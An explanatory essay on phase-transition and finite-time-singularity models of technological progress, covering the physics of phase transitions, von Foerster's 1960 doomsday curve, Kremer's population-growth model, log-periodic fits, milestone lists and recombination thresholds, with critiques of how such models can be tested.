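# Phase-transition models of technological progress and how they can be tested

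## What is a phase transition, and what could the term mean for technology?

A phase-transition model of technological progress treats a change in the pace of invention or economic growth the way physicists treat freezing or magnetisation, as a change in the behaviour of a whole system that happens when some condition passes a particular value. Writers have applied the idea to the beginnings of farming and industry, and to what futurists call the technological singularity, a possible future event in which technology would advance so fast that present trends would be a poor guide to what comes next. The mathematics differs a good deal from one writer to another, and "phase transition" has a fairly exact meaning in some models but is closer to a figure of speech in others.

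### Freezing water and heated iron

Water in a freezer cools steadily, and at first little else about it changes. At 0 °C it starts turning to ice, which is about 8 per cent less dense, and no part of the water passes through the densities in between. Temperature is the control parameter, the condition whose change causes the transition. Density can serve as the order parameter, the quantity that shows which phase the system is in. A transition in which the order parameter jumps is abrupt (physicists say "first-order"). The two phases coexist during such a transition, as when ice spreads through water from small seeds.

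Iron loses its magnetism through a continuous transition. Each atom in a bar of iron acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, and neighbouring spins tend to line up, while heat jostles them out of line. The bar can stay magnetised without an outside magnet only below about 770 °C, the Curie point of iron. As the bar warms towards that point, its magnetisation shrinks more and more steeply and reaches zero without a jump. Temperature is again the control parameter, and magnetisation is the order parameter.

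The physicist Leo Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, sorts all phase transitions into these two classes and works through the simplest theory of the magnet. The trick is to replace the neighbours of each spin by their average, m. The spin responds to that average, and since all the spins are alike, its own average has to come out as m again:

m = tanh(m·T_c/T)

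T is the absolute temperature, T_c is the Curie point, and tanh is a curve that leaves zero with a slope of 1 and then levels off. When T is above T_c, a small alignment among the neighbours produces a smaller one in the spin, so any chance alignment dies away. When T is below T_c, a small alignment produces a larger one, and the feedback behind magnetism becomes strong enough to sustain itself, so the alignment grows until the curve levels off.

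Close to the Curie point, this equation makes m proportional to (T_c − T)^(1/2). The power, 1/2, is a critical exponent, which governs how fast a quantity grows or shrinks near a critical point. Liquid and vapour also have a critical point, a temperature and pressure at which the difference between their densities falls to zero. The same kind of theory gives an exponent of 1/2 for that difference, but measurements give about 1/3. If the distance to the critical temperature is halved, the density difference should fall to 71 per cent of its previous value according to the theory, but with the measured exponent it falls to 79 per cent. Johannes van der Waals, who built the theory of fluids in the 1870s, knew of the mismatch, but according to Kadanoff hardly anyone else worried about it for decades.

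The theory goes wrong near the critical point because it ignores how fluctuations in one place affect those in another. The range of that influence is called the correlation length, which is roughly the distance over which the direction of one spin helps predict the direction of another. Far from the Curie point, it is a few atoms. At the Curie point, in an infinitely large magnet, it is infinite, so even distant spins are correlated, although each spin interacts only with its neighbours.

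Strictly speaking, as Kadanoff stresses, only an infinitely large system can have a phase transition. In statistical mechanics, all the bulk properties of a material come from a sum with one smooth term for each possible arrangement of its atoms, and a finite sum of smooth terms is itself smooth. A finite object therefore has a steep but smooth change, which gets steeper as the object gets bigger. This rounding-off is called a finite-size effect. Nobody notices it in a piece of iron, because ordinary samples have something like 10^23 constituents. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) proposes a practical test along these lines, which is to compare systems of increasing size and see whether their behaviour approaches that of the infinite one.

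### A growth law that reaches infinity

Most of the models of technology start from one equation:

dN/dt = cN^(1+ε)

N is a measure of the level of technology, such as the number of inventions, the population or the output of the world economy. The left side is the growth of N per unit of time, and c is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent, ε, sets how strongly the existing stock speeds up its own growth. In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) use a simple model in which any two existing inventions can combine into a new one. The number of pairs grows roughly as N², so ε = 1.

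If ε is zero, N grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth, and each doubling takes as long as the last. If ε is negative, growth is slower than exponential (ε = −1 gives a straight line). The interesting case is a positive ε. The time N needs to double follows from rearranging the equation to dt = dN/(cN^(1+ε)) and adding up the small steps from N to 2N:

doubling time = (1 − 2^(−ε)) / (εcN^ε)

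Now start from 2N instead of N. The only thing that changes is N^ε in the denominator, which becomes 2^ε times as large, so the next doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. The one after that is shorter by the same factor, and so on without end. An endless series of terms that shrink by a fixed factor has a finite sum, here the first doubling time divided by 1 − 2^(−ε). N therefore doubles infinitely many times before a finite date. Writing N₀ for the starting value and t* for the date, counted from the start:

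t* = 1/(εcN₀^ε)

N(t) = [εc(t* − t)]^(−1/ε)

This is hyperbolic growth, and t* is its finite-time singularity.

If ε = 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years, the second takes 50, the third 25 and the fourth 12.5, and the curve diverges after 200 years. Growth looks unremarkable for most of that time. It starts at half a per cent a year, and N has only quadrupled after 150 years. The first ten doublings, a growth of about a thousandfold, take 199.8 years, and all the later ones occur in the last 71 days.

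The date depends heavily on ε, as the same first doubling of 100 years shows:

| Growth exponent ε | Each doubling time, as a multiple of the one before | Years until the curve diverges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | never |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | about 14,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.933 | about 1,490 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 341 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 133 |

So any positive ε gives divergence, but if ε is very small, nobody could distinguish the curve from an exponential for thousands of years.

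The predicted time to divergence depends on what "doubling time" means. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same law to AI systems that help to build better AI systems, using illustrative values of ε = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the curve diverges after 19 months. If 4.5 months is how long doubling would take at today's growth rate, the curve diverges after 16.65 months, because growth speeds up and the first doubling takes less than 4.5 months.

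In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working on such models believes N would actually become infinite at t*. The usual view is that the equation stops matching the world before t*, as an exponential stops matching a population that is running out of food. It can still accurately describe a long stretch of growth before then. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without having a singularity. If the right-hand side of the law is N·log N, N grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially, and stays finite at every date. A power of N is a convenient choice of formula, and the sharp date results partly from that choice. Evidence that growth has been faster than exponential is therefore not yet evidence of a t*.

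### How the term reached technology

The idea that technological progress might go to infinity is older than any of these equations. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) finds it in the American historian Henry Adams, who wrote in 1909 that technological progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. The word "singularity" is usually traced to the mathematician John von Neumann. In his memoir *John von Neumann* (1958), his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The metaphor comes from mathematics and does not refer to phases.

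The idea of phases came from other sources, including an informal post to a mailing list. In *Phase transitions and Singularities*, posted in May 2001, the programmer Hal Finney (2001) responded to another member's remark that humankind might be nearing a "critical phase". He wondered whether the singularity could be a phase transition in human affairs, like melting or boiling, into a state with many more degrees of freedom. Boiling starts with bubbles at the bottom of the pan, so he suggested that the singularity might start in a small group and spread as more people joined or had to join. Water can also change from liquid to vapour without boiling, because the line between the two phases ends at a critical point and the water can be taken around it. Humanity might similarly pass through a "soft" singularity so gradually that nobody noticed. Finney called the analogy "somewhat ill-fitting".

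Anders Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Phase transitions and Singularities*, replied the next day with a sketch of a phase diagram. One axis was a species' power over the outside world and the other its power over its own form. A species might cross into the high-power region on one axis before the other, which would make two singularities. Sandberg thought sequences of singularities were possible but did not rate this divided version very likely. He also asked about heats of transition. Just as ice needs energy to melt, some social transitions might need a great deal of work, while others might proceed on their own. He gave no numbers, but by choosing axes he at least proposed what the control parameters are, which the word "singularity" alone does not specify.

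In a later survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" found in the literature. One is a phase transition, which he defines as a shift to new forms of organisation, such as machine intelligences succeeding humans. He lists accelerating change, intelligence explosion and infinite progress separately, so on his list a phase transition and a diverging growth curve can each occur without the other. He also quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who try to connect the two by interpreting a singularity in a growth curve as a kind of critical point that marks an abrupt change of regime.

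### Three kinds of model

The growth law makes it fairly easy to distinguish the models described as phase transitions, because they differ in how ε and c behave.

A critical-date model holds both constant, with ε above zero, and fits the curve to a historical record to find t*. The best-known case is the hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, with a critical date of 13 November 2026. Time must serve as the control parameter here, and t* corresponds to the Curie point. N is more like the magnet's susceptibility, which measures how strongly it responds to a weak outside field, than its order parameter, magnetisation, which goes to zero at the critical point while N goes to infinity. In the simple theory, susceptibility just above the Curie point grows as 1/(T − T_c), the same hyperbola that N follows when ε = 1. The power −1/ε then corresponds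 to a critical exponent.

The mathematics matches well, but the physical comparison is odd. An experimenter can hold a magnet one degree from its Curie point for as long as she likes, but nobody can hold history one year short of t*, the date of the singularity. The equation also doesn't describe any phase after t*. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, interpret the singularity as a transition, smoothed by finite-size effects, to qualitatively new behaviour. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) is looser still, interpreting a vertical asymptote as a possible phase transition, change of regime, disaster or breakthrough, though the curve gives no basis for choosing between them.

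In a threshold model, the question is whether ε is above zero. The control parameter is the feature of the economy or of research that determines ε. Solé and colleagues use two control parameters, the number of earlier inventions that go into a new one and the rate at which old inventions fall out of use. Their phase diagram shows a boundary between the combinations that lead to a singularity and those that don't. Li and colleagues use the ratio between the returns to research effort and the rate at which ideas get harder to find, with the threshold at 1.

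This is the closest of the three to the physics. It even has an order parameter that behaves like magnetisation. If g is the initial growth rate, the time to divergence is 1/(εg), and its reciprocal, εg, measures how explosive the growth is. This measure is zero below the threshold, where there is no divergence, and rises from zero in proportion to ε above it, so the transition is continuous with a critical exponent of 1. The mechanism is similar too, since both the magnet and the research economy have a feedback loop that either sustains itself or fades. But as the table above shows, growth in a world that has just crossed the threshold, with ε at 0.01, still looks exponential for a very long time, so the model's change of phase would not be visible in the data.

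A growth-mode model sets ε to zero for long stretches and lets c jump. History then consists of roughly exponential phases with fast changes between them, as in the economist Robin Hanson's account of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own typical doubling time. The growth rate is a natural order parameter because it is nearly constant within a phase and very different in the next. This resembles freezing more than the magnet, and Finney's bubbles fit it rather well, since farming and factories both began in a few places and spread. The control parameter is much less clear. It might be the accumulated stock of technology, the size of the economy, or the arrival of one particular technique, and a model can fit the jumps closely without showing which one it is.

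The three kinds are easier to tell apart in equations than in historical data. At low resolution, a series of exponential phases, each shorter and faster than the last, looks a lot like a hyperbola, and disruptions from wars and plagues can make a smooth hyperbola look like a series of phases.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Physicists measure a critical exponent by taking a sample through its critical point many times, then repeating the experiment with other samples. Very different materials often share an exponent, which is the main reason to trust the underlying theory. World history is only one sample, so an estimate of ε from it can't be checked against other worlds, and there is no general result about what the value should be. Physicists can also measure how a transition sharpens as the sample grows, but in history the term "finite-size effects" mostly refers to whatever will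 make the curve bend before t*.

A subtler difficulty is that the theory of the magnet assumes equilibrium. It gives the probability of each arrangement of spins at a fixed temperature once the spins have had time to settle, so a phase diagram can assign a phase to every temperature regardless of the magnet's history. A growing economy never settles. Its state in 1800 depended on its state in 1799, and no resting state corresponds to a given level of technology. History could still contain a phase transition, since physicists also study transitions in systems out of equilibrium. But results about magnets and fluids do not automatically apply, so a sharp threshold in a model of technology has to follow from the model's own equations.

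Causes are also harder to establish for technology than for magnetism. A bar of iron that loses its magnetism when heated can regain it when cooled, and an experimenter can show that temperature causes the change by varying it while keeping everything else fixed. Nobody can rerun history from 1700 with a different coal price to see whether industrialization still happens. Population, literacy, trade and energy use all rose around the industrial revolution, and each is a candidate for the control parameter. Fitting a model to the historical record can show that growth changed, and roughly when, without ruling out any of these candidates.

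## Can history be fitted by a curve that diverges at a critical date?

Modellers have fitted diverging curves to world population more often than to any other record. Until about two centuries ago, population was also a rough measure of technology, because better tools and crops mostly increased the number of people without making the average person much richer.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from an assumption that biologists usually make about animals, which is that crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and they doubted that this held for a species that can communicate. People who communicate can form coalitions, until humankind is in effect one player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition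 might play better. So they let the growth rate rise with a power of the population. This is the growth law with a positive ε, and they wrote its solution as

N = K/(t* − t)^k

where K is a constant and k is 1/ε. They searched the literature for estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, left out those that seemed to be copies of others, and fitted the curve by least squares. The result was k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 and t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50. Counted in days, 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, a Friday. The typical distance between an estimate and the curve was 7 per cent.

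Since ε is almost exactly 1, the population on this curve always doubles in about half the time remaining before the critical date. The paper is partly a joke (it predicts that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death"), though its call for families of little more than two children seems serious. In early October 2026, five weeks before the critical date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

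The table compares the formula with later population estimates. The economist Michael Kremer lists the estimates up to 1960 in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The higher figure for the year 1 and the dates at which the population passed 4 and 6 billion come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
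| 1 | 95 million | 170 to 300 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1800 | 830 million | 900 million |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | just over 4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 7.8 billion |

The disagreement at the top of the table gets less attention than the one at the bottom. If the later estimates are right, two to three times as many people were alive in the year 1 as the formula gives, so the close fit over two thousand years was partly a product of the estimates available in 1960. The formula does surprisingly well at some much earlier dates. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, and Kremer's table has 125,000. But it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

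The forecast still looked good long after the growth rate had departed from it. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that in 1994, half-way to the date, the population was still above the formula's prediction. The curve's growth rate equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.5 per cent in 1960, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. The real rate peaked at about 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell. It dropped below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, but by then the population had built up enough of a lead to stay ahead for another two decades.

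### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and his colleagues chose their equation because it seemed plausible and then found that it fitted. Kremer derived nearly the same equation from economics. He started from the premise that technology is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a larger population should get more inventions and share all of them.

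The model has three parts. In the first, output depends on the level of technology, A, and the population, p. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last:

output = A·p^α, with α below 1

Income per person is therefore A·p^(α−1), which rises with technology and falls with population. The second part comes from Thomas Malthus. When income is above a certain level, y₀, the population grows, and when it is below y₀, the population shrinks. In the simple version this happens at once, so income is always y₀ and the population is whatever the technology can support:

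p = (A/y₀)^(1/(1−α))

If landowners' share of output, 1 − α, is one third, the population rises with the cube of technology, and a 1 per cent improvement supports about 3 per cent more people. In the third part, everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage, so technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the three together gives

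growth rate of p = [g/(1−α)]·p

This is the growth law with ε = 1, so twice as many people means twice the growth rate.

Kremer shows that the argument holds even if inventions don't improve technology by a fixed percentage. That assumption seems the weakest, since improving an already advanced technology by 1 per cent may take more work. If each invention adds a fixed amount instead, ε falls from 1 to α, about two thirds, which is still above zero. As long as food limits the population, any improvement in technology leads to more inventors, which is enough to keep growth accelerating.

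### Kremer's two tests

Kremer first checked whether the population grew faster when it was larger, using 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. In the simplest regression, each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and the line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. Population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth. Three other sets of historical estimates gave slopes from 0.50 to 0.82. When he estimated the exponent ε from the data, he got values between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the years after 1960 were included, though he advised treating these values with caution.

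A few points from the last two centuries can produce a very good fit, because large populations and high growth rates both occur at the end of the record. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, the share of variation explained fell to 62 per cent, although the slope hardly changed. He reports average population growth of 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from then until 1600, so growth only about doubled. Strict proportionality to population would have made it about thirteen times as fast, since the average population, interpolated from his table, was about 20 million in the earlier period and 270 million in the later one. Kremer sees signs of a break around 200 BC and suggests that the settlement of new land may have raised early growth. The record is much stronger evidence that growth accelerated than it is for any particular exponent.

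Kremer's second test compares places instead of dates, because anything that rose over the same millennia could have caused the acceleration. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from each other. If the regions began with similar technology and similar population densities, the largest had the most inventors and should have been furthest ahead by 1500. Kremer set the model's one free constant to match the Old World's population density, then calculated the other regions' densities.

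| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Model's density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the constant) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and farming, the Australians were hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If the order were random, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of it matching the order of size for the four regions that were still inhabited, and a 1 in 120 chance for all five.

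The second test gets closer to causation, because an influence that grew with time would have affected every region. But it has only five cases, and larger continents also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more climates to try them in. The model fits the regions' population densities less well than their ranking. It predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas, and it needs a constant about six times the one from the first test. Kremer suggests several reasons, including an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BC and the limited contact across the Sahara. So there is decent evidence that larger populations innovated faster, but less evidence that the growth rate exactly doubled with each doubling of population, as it must to put the critical date in the 2020s.

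### How growth left the curve

Kremer's fuller model also explains why hyperbolic growth could not last. Population can't adjust instantly, because there is a limit to how fast people can have children. When technology improves slowly, births keep up and income stays near y₀. As progress speeds up, population lags and income rises. Families at first have more surviving children, but above some level of income they have fewer, because education is costly and parents' time becomes more valuable. Population then grows more slowly even though technology is still improving.

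The acceleration stopped because better technology no longer led to more people, though more people may still lead to better technology. Von Foerster and his colleagues had in mind a different disaster, a shortage of food or space. In his post *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) says this break in the loop is how the singularity was cancelled. He adds that AI could restart the loop by letting money buy researchers, so progress would no longer have to wait for children to grow up.

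### Why the critical date moves

When ε = 1, the reciprocal of the population, 1/N, falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the critical date t*, so two population estimates are enough to calculate t*. The table lists the dates calculated this way from the figures in Kremer's list and, in the last row, from the years in which the population reached 5 and 6 billion.

| Years used | Critical date |
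|---|---|
| 1 and 1000 | 2788 |
| 1000 and 1500 | 2328 |
| 1500 and 1700 | 2159 |
| 1700 and 1800 | 2010 |
| 1800 and 1900 | 2024 |
| 1900 and 1960 | 2030 |
| 1987 and 1999 | 2059 |

The predicted date moved by only 20 years between 1700 and 1960, which helps explain why the curve was convincing in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted their date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But this convergence can't show that the date is real. If growth stops accelerating, the line flattens and the date recedes, and if growth speeds up for any reason, such as a fall in infant deaths, the date comes closer.

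Second, even when everyone uses the same years, a late date with a small ε can produce almost the same curve as an earlier date with a larger ε, at least over the period with data. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette found many combinations of date and exponent that fitted about equally well, with typical errors that differed by only a few per cent. Their best fit of a plain power law to United Nations figures up to 1998 put the singularity in 2078, half a century after von Foerster's date, with an ε of about 0.5 instead of 1.

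The margin of ±5.5 years in the 1960 paper doesn't cover either problem. It measures how precisely the data determine t* if the population follows the curve and the errors in different years are independent. But a plague lowers the population for generations, and the economist David Roodman has since built a model with lasting shocks of this kind. The fitting procedure also can't show that there is no critical date, because a hyperbola always has one. Pedersen, who fits hyperbolas to AI data in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, acknowledges choosing the curve because it reaches infinity at a finite time.

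### Waves that shorten towards the date

Johansen and Sornette thought that some of the scatter around the curve was a pattern. They added a wave to the power law:

N(t) = A + (t* − t)^(−1/ε)·[B + C·cos(ω·ln(t* − t) + φ)]

Here A, B and C are constants, φ sets the starting point of the wave and ω sets how fast it oscillates. The wave is log-periodic, meaning it repeats regularly in the logarithm of the time left until the critical date, so each cycle is shorter than the one before. With their value of ω, about 6.3, the time left shrinks by a factor of 2.7 from one peak to the next. If one peak comes 1,000 years before the critical date, the next three come about 370, 137 and 50 years before it. Physicists have found similar waves in materials that are about to break, where small cracks grow and join in bursts.

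Including the wave cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size. The best fit gave a date of 2056, and a second solution gave 2079. To test the result's stability, Johansen and Sornette repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, leaving out up to three of the earliest or latest points or adding the 1999 population of 6 billion. Seven versions gave similar results, which they used for their published date of 2052 ± 10. The exception was the version that ended in 1970, when they say population growth peaked. The results therefore agree only when the data include at least part of the slowdown.

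The early waves also rest on very little data. After the year 0, the next points in the series are at 1000, 1250 and 1500, and three points can't show much of an oscillation over 1,500 years. The wave also adds three adjustable numbers to the four in the plain curve, so a better fit was to be expected.

Johansen and Sornette put more weight on the fact that the economy seemed to have the same critical date. A more elaborate version of their formula, fitted to two centuries of the Dow Jones share index, gave 2053. But many versions of that curve fitted the index, so they kept only those with parameters close to the ones they had found before stock market crashes. The fit gave a testable forecast that the index would reach between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018 to 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, so the forecast was a few years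 early for the first two levels, which is respectable for an extrapolation made in 2000. However, steady exponential growth of about 6 per cent a year from 11,000 would also have brought the index to 40,000 in the early 2020s, so this success is only weak evidence for a singularity.

They knew that population growth was already slowing, and attributed this to finite-size effects, which would have set in about 80 years before the critical date, or 4 per cent of the two thousand years in the data. That may be right, but it makes the model very hard to refute, because continued acceleration would support a singularity in 2052 and a slowdown would mean that the transition had begun. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey proposes a stricter test of the same kind of model, using measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete. If the fit put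 the critical time between 2028 and 2030, and 2030 passed without a change of regime, the model would be wrong.

### Time in the place of temperature

*Singularity and phase transition 2*, the second of two posts on the internet forum LessWrong, develops the idea that population might have become the wrong thing to measure. The first post had treated time as the control parameter and proposed that knowledge, the level of technology and the interdependence of people who live far apart should grow as powers of the time left before the critical date. Interdependence would correspond to a magnet's correlation length.

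The second post gives equations for the population, N, and the level of science, S:

dN/dt = C₁NS

dS/dt = C₂SN

C₁ and C₂ are constants. Dividing one equation by the other shows that N and S rise in a fixed ratio, so each soon grows in proportion to its own square, and both diverge at the same date. But the model could fail for one before the other. Population growth might hit a biological limit, or science might first produce a superhuman AI. In fact, people began having fewer children long before either happened. The post doesn't add a correction for this, since with enough corrections the equations could fit almost anything. Instead, it suggests replacing N with "science-producing power", a combination of people and computers. Population growth slowed at roughly the same time as computers spread, so the combined quantity might have stayed on the hyperbola.

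The first post had warned that this search could easily go wrong. There are many things to measure, such as published papers, computer code, data and computing power, and many ways to combine them, so somebody who tries enough of them will eventually find a power law by cherry-picking. As a partial safeguard, the post looked back at von Foerster's 1960 forecast, which put the date 66 years away. Common predictions of a singularity between 2030 and 2100 would put it 70 to 140 years after 1960, so the old forecast might be wrong by at most a factor of two. This is weak support, because it compares one forecast with other forecasts and the event they all concern has not happened.

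Commenters checked some of the numbers and found little sign of a hyperbola. The cost of computing has fallen roughly exponentially and the chip industry has grown roughly exponentially, so total computing power should have grown exponentially too. A chart of the world's stored data also looked exponential, although it may have been an idealised drawing. Communication capacity seemed to grow faster than exponentially between 1986 and 2007, but the commenter who found this guessed that the growth had since slowed. The proposer replied that human brainpower has to be added to that of the machines.

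Adding computing power to human research capacity could create the pattern the proposal is meant to detect. Suppose that human research capacity grows by 1 per cent a year and computing power by 40 per cent. The total grows by about 1 per cent a year while people do nearly all the work, and its growth rate climbs towards 40 per cent as computers take over a larger share. During the climb, the total appears to grow hyperbolically, even though neither part grows faster than exponentially. The growth rate then levels off. Because the proposal leaves the exchange rate between a brain and a computer to be found by fitting, the modeller can also choose when the climb takes place. To avoid this, the modeller would have to fix the exchange rate on other grounds first, then check whether the growth rate keeps rising after computers dominate.

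### Lists of milestones

Some writers avoid the choice of a single quantity by counting turning points. Their lists run from the origin of the Milky Way through the Cambrian explosion of animal life to events such as the rise of democracy, and the gaps between entries get shorter and shorter. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fit two such lists. They take one divided by the gap between neighbouring events as the rate of progress, and find these curves, in milestones per year:

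2.054/(2029 − t) and 1.886/(2027 − t)

On both curves, the gap before the next milestone is roughly half the time left until the critical date. In late 2026, the first curve gives almost one milestone a year, each supposedly comparable to the Cambrian explosion.

The curves resemble the one for population, but Bellina and colleagues argue that they describe a different process. The number of people follows a hyperbola, whereas here the rate of new events does, and the total number of events rises only as a logarithm. Bellina and colleagues derive both patterns from models in which existing things combine, but warn that the singularity appears only when the models treat time as continuous. If growth happens in separate steps, the total can become enormous but is finite after any number of steps, so they advise against using the fitted values for long-term prediction.

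A more basic objection is that people remember and record recent events in more detail. Suppose that someone lists as many events from the last 100 to 1,000 years as from the last 1,000 to 10,000, and as many again from each earlier period ten times as long. Many people would find that a balanced list. But the number of events per year then falls in inverse proportion to their age, and the rate is

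constant/(date of the list − t)

This is the kind of hyperbola found in the fits, and it diverges at the date when the author writes the list. On a scale of billions of years, 2027 and 2029 are indistinguishable from the present. The objection therefore accounts for both the shape of the curves and the date at which they diverge, without any acceleration in history.

Johansen and Sornette mention another list, of economic crises in Western civilisation, that gives a critical date of 2080 ± 30. Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou analysed its 14 dates and found the fit highly significant. The list includes two crises in ancient Egypt, 2,100 years apart, and four in Great Britain between 1775 and 1935. Crises may have become more frequent, but the difference could also arise because historians know far more about Britain's economy than about ancient Egypt's. The significance test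 can't separate these explanations, because it is based on how regularly the listed events are spaced and doesn't test how they were chosen.

Older lists of milestones might help distinguish a real critical date from a preference for recent events. If a scholar in 1800 had listed the great turning points of history, the intervals between them would converge on the 2020s if the critical date were real, but on about 1800 if the scholar had favored recent events. Researchers could also set a rule for what counts as a milestone before looking at any dates and apply it equally to every century, although this is difficult because most of what happened in earlier centuries left no record.

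## Can the recombination of inventions create a threshold for explosive growth?

In Kremer's model, growth accelerates because a growing population has more ideas. Recombination could speed up growth even if the population stayed the same. People make many inventions by combining older ones, as the Wright brothers did with a glider, propellers and a petrol engine. Each new invention becomes a possible part of later ones, but inventions also go out of use. A model that includes both effects can have a threshold, with explosive growth on one side and ordinary growth on the other.

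### Combination against obsolescence

The two control parameters of Solé and colleagues are k, the average number of earlier inventions in a new one, and the ageing exponent, γ, which sets how quickly old inventions fall out of use. Number the inventions from 1 to N in order of appearance, so that N − τ others have appeared since invention τ. The relative chance that an inventor uses invention τ is then

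(N − τ)^(−γ)

If γ is 0.5, an invention that 10,000 others have followed is a tenth as likely to be used as one that only 100 have followed. Adding up these chances over all N inventions gives the usable stock:

usable stock = N^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.5, a million inventions are worth only 2,000 new ones. Each new invention needs k parts from this stock, so the number of usable combinations grows as its kth power. If inventors turn a fixed share of them into inventions each year, then

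dN/dt = cN^(k(1−γ))

This is the growth law with ε = k(1 − γ) − 1. Growth is explosive when ε is positive, which means when k is larger than

k_c = 1/(1 − γ)

On a phase diagram with γ on the horizontal axis and k on the vertical axis, the boundary starts at k = 1 when γ = 0 and nothing ages. It passes through k = 2 at γ = 0.5 and k = 4 at γ = 0.75, then rises without limit as γ approaches 1. Growth is explosive above the curve. If γ is larger than 1, the usable stock levels off however many inventions accumulate, so no value of k is large enough for explosive growth.

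Suppose that inventors combine things in pairs (k = 2) and that the first doubling takes 100 years. If γ is 0.25, then ε is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and the number of inventions diverges after 341 years. If γ is 0.75, then ε is −0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and the number of inventions grows almost sixfold in 341 years. At the boundary, where ε is 0, growth is exponential and the number grows about elevenfold over the same period.

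The weak point is the fixed share, because when the stock doubles, the number of pairs quadruples, and people have to examine four times as many pairs per year. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016), which contains the published version of the model, mentions that people's limited ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones may restrict growth, a point taken from the economist Martin Weitzman. The model doesn't include this limit, so k_c is the threshold for an economy whose capacity to examine pairs always keeps up with the number of pairs.

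### Why faster forgetting removes the threshold

With the ageing rule above, even very old inventions keep some chance of use. Solé and colleagues also try exponential ageing, in which the chance falls as e^(−γ(N−τ)). The usable stock becomes (1 − e^(−γN))/γ, and for pairs the growth law is

dN/dt = (c/γ²)·(1 − e^(−γN))²

While N is small, the bracket is close to γN, so the right-hand side is close to cN² and growth is hyperbolic. When N is large, the bracket is close to 1 and inventions arrive at the constant rate c/γ². Old inventions then go out of use as fast as new ones appear, leaving a growing stock of obsolete technology that the paper calls a "black hole".

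In the numerical example, 1/γ is 500,000 inventions and the initial stock is 5,000. A hyperbola fitted to the early growth would diverge in year 250. The full equation gives about 144,000 inventions in that year, and growth later settles to 200,000 inventions a year. An observer in year 200 would have found that a hyperbola fitted the data extremely well, and would have seen no sign that growth would become linear. The same shift to linear growth happens for every k above 1, so there is no threshold for explosive growth with this kind of ageing.

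That result depends on measuring age by the number of later inventions. If a fixed share δ of the usable stock, U, went out of use each *year* instead, the equation for pairs would be dU/dt = cU² − δU. Gains exceed losses when U is larger than δ/c, so the singularity returns if the initial stock is above that threshold. The model's prediction therefore depends heavily on whether inventions go out of use because better ones replace them or simply because time passes.

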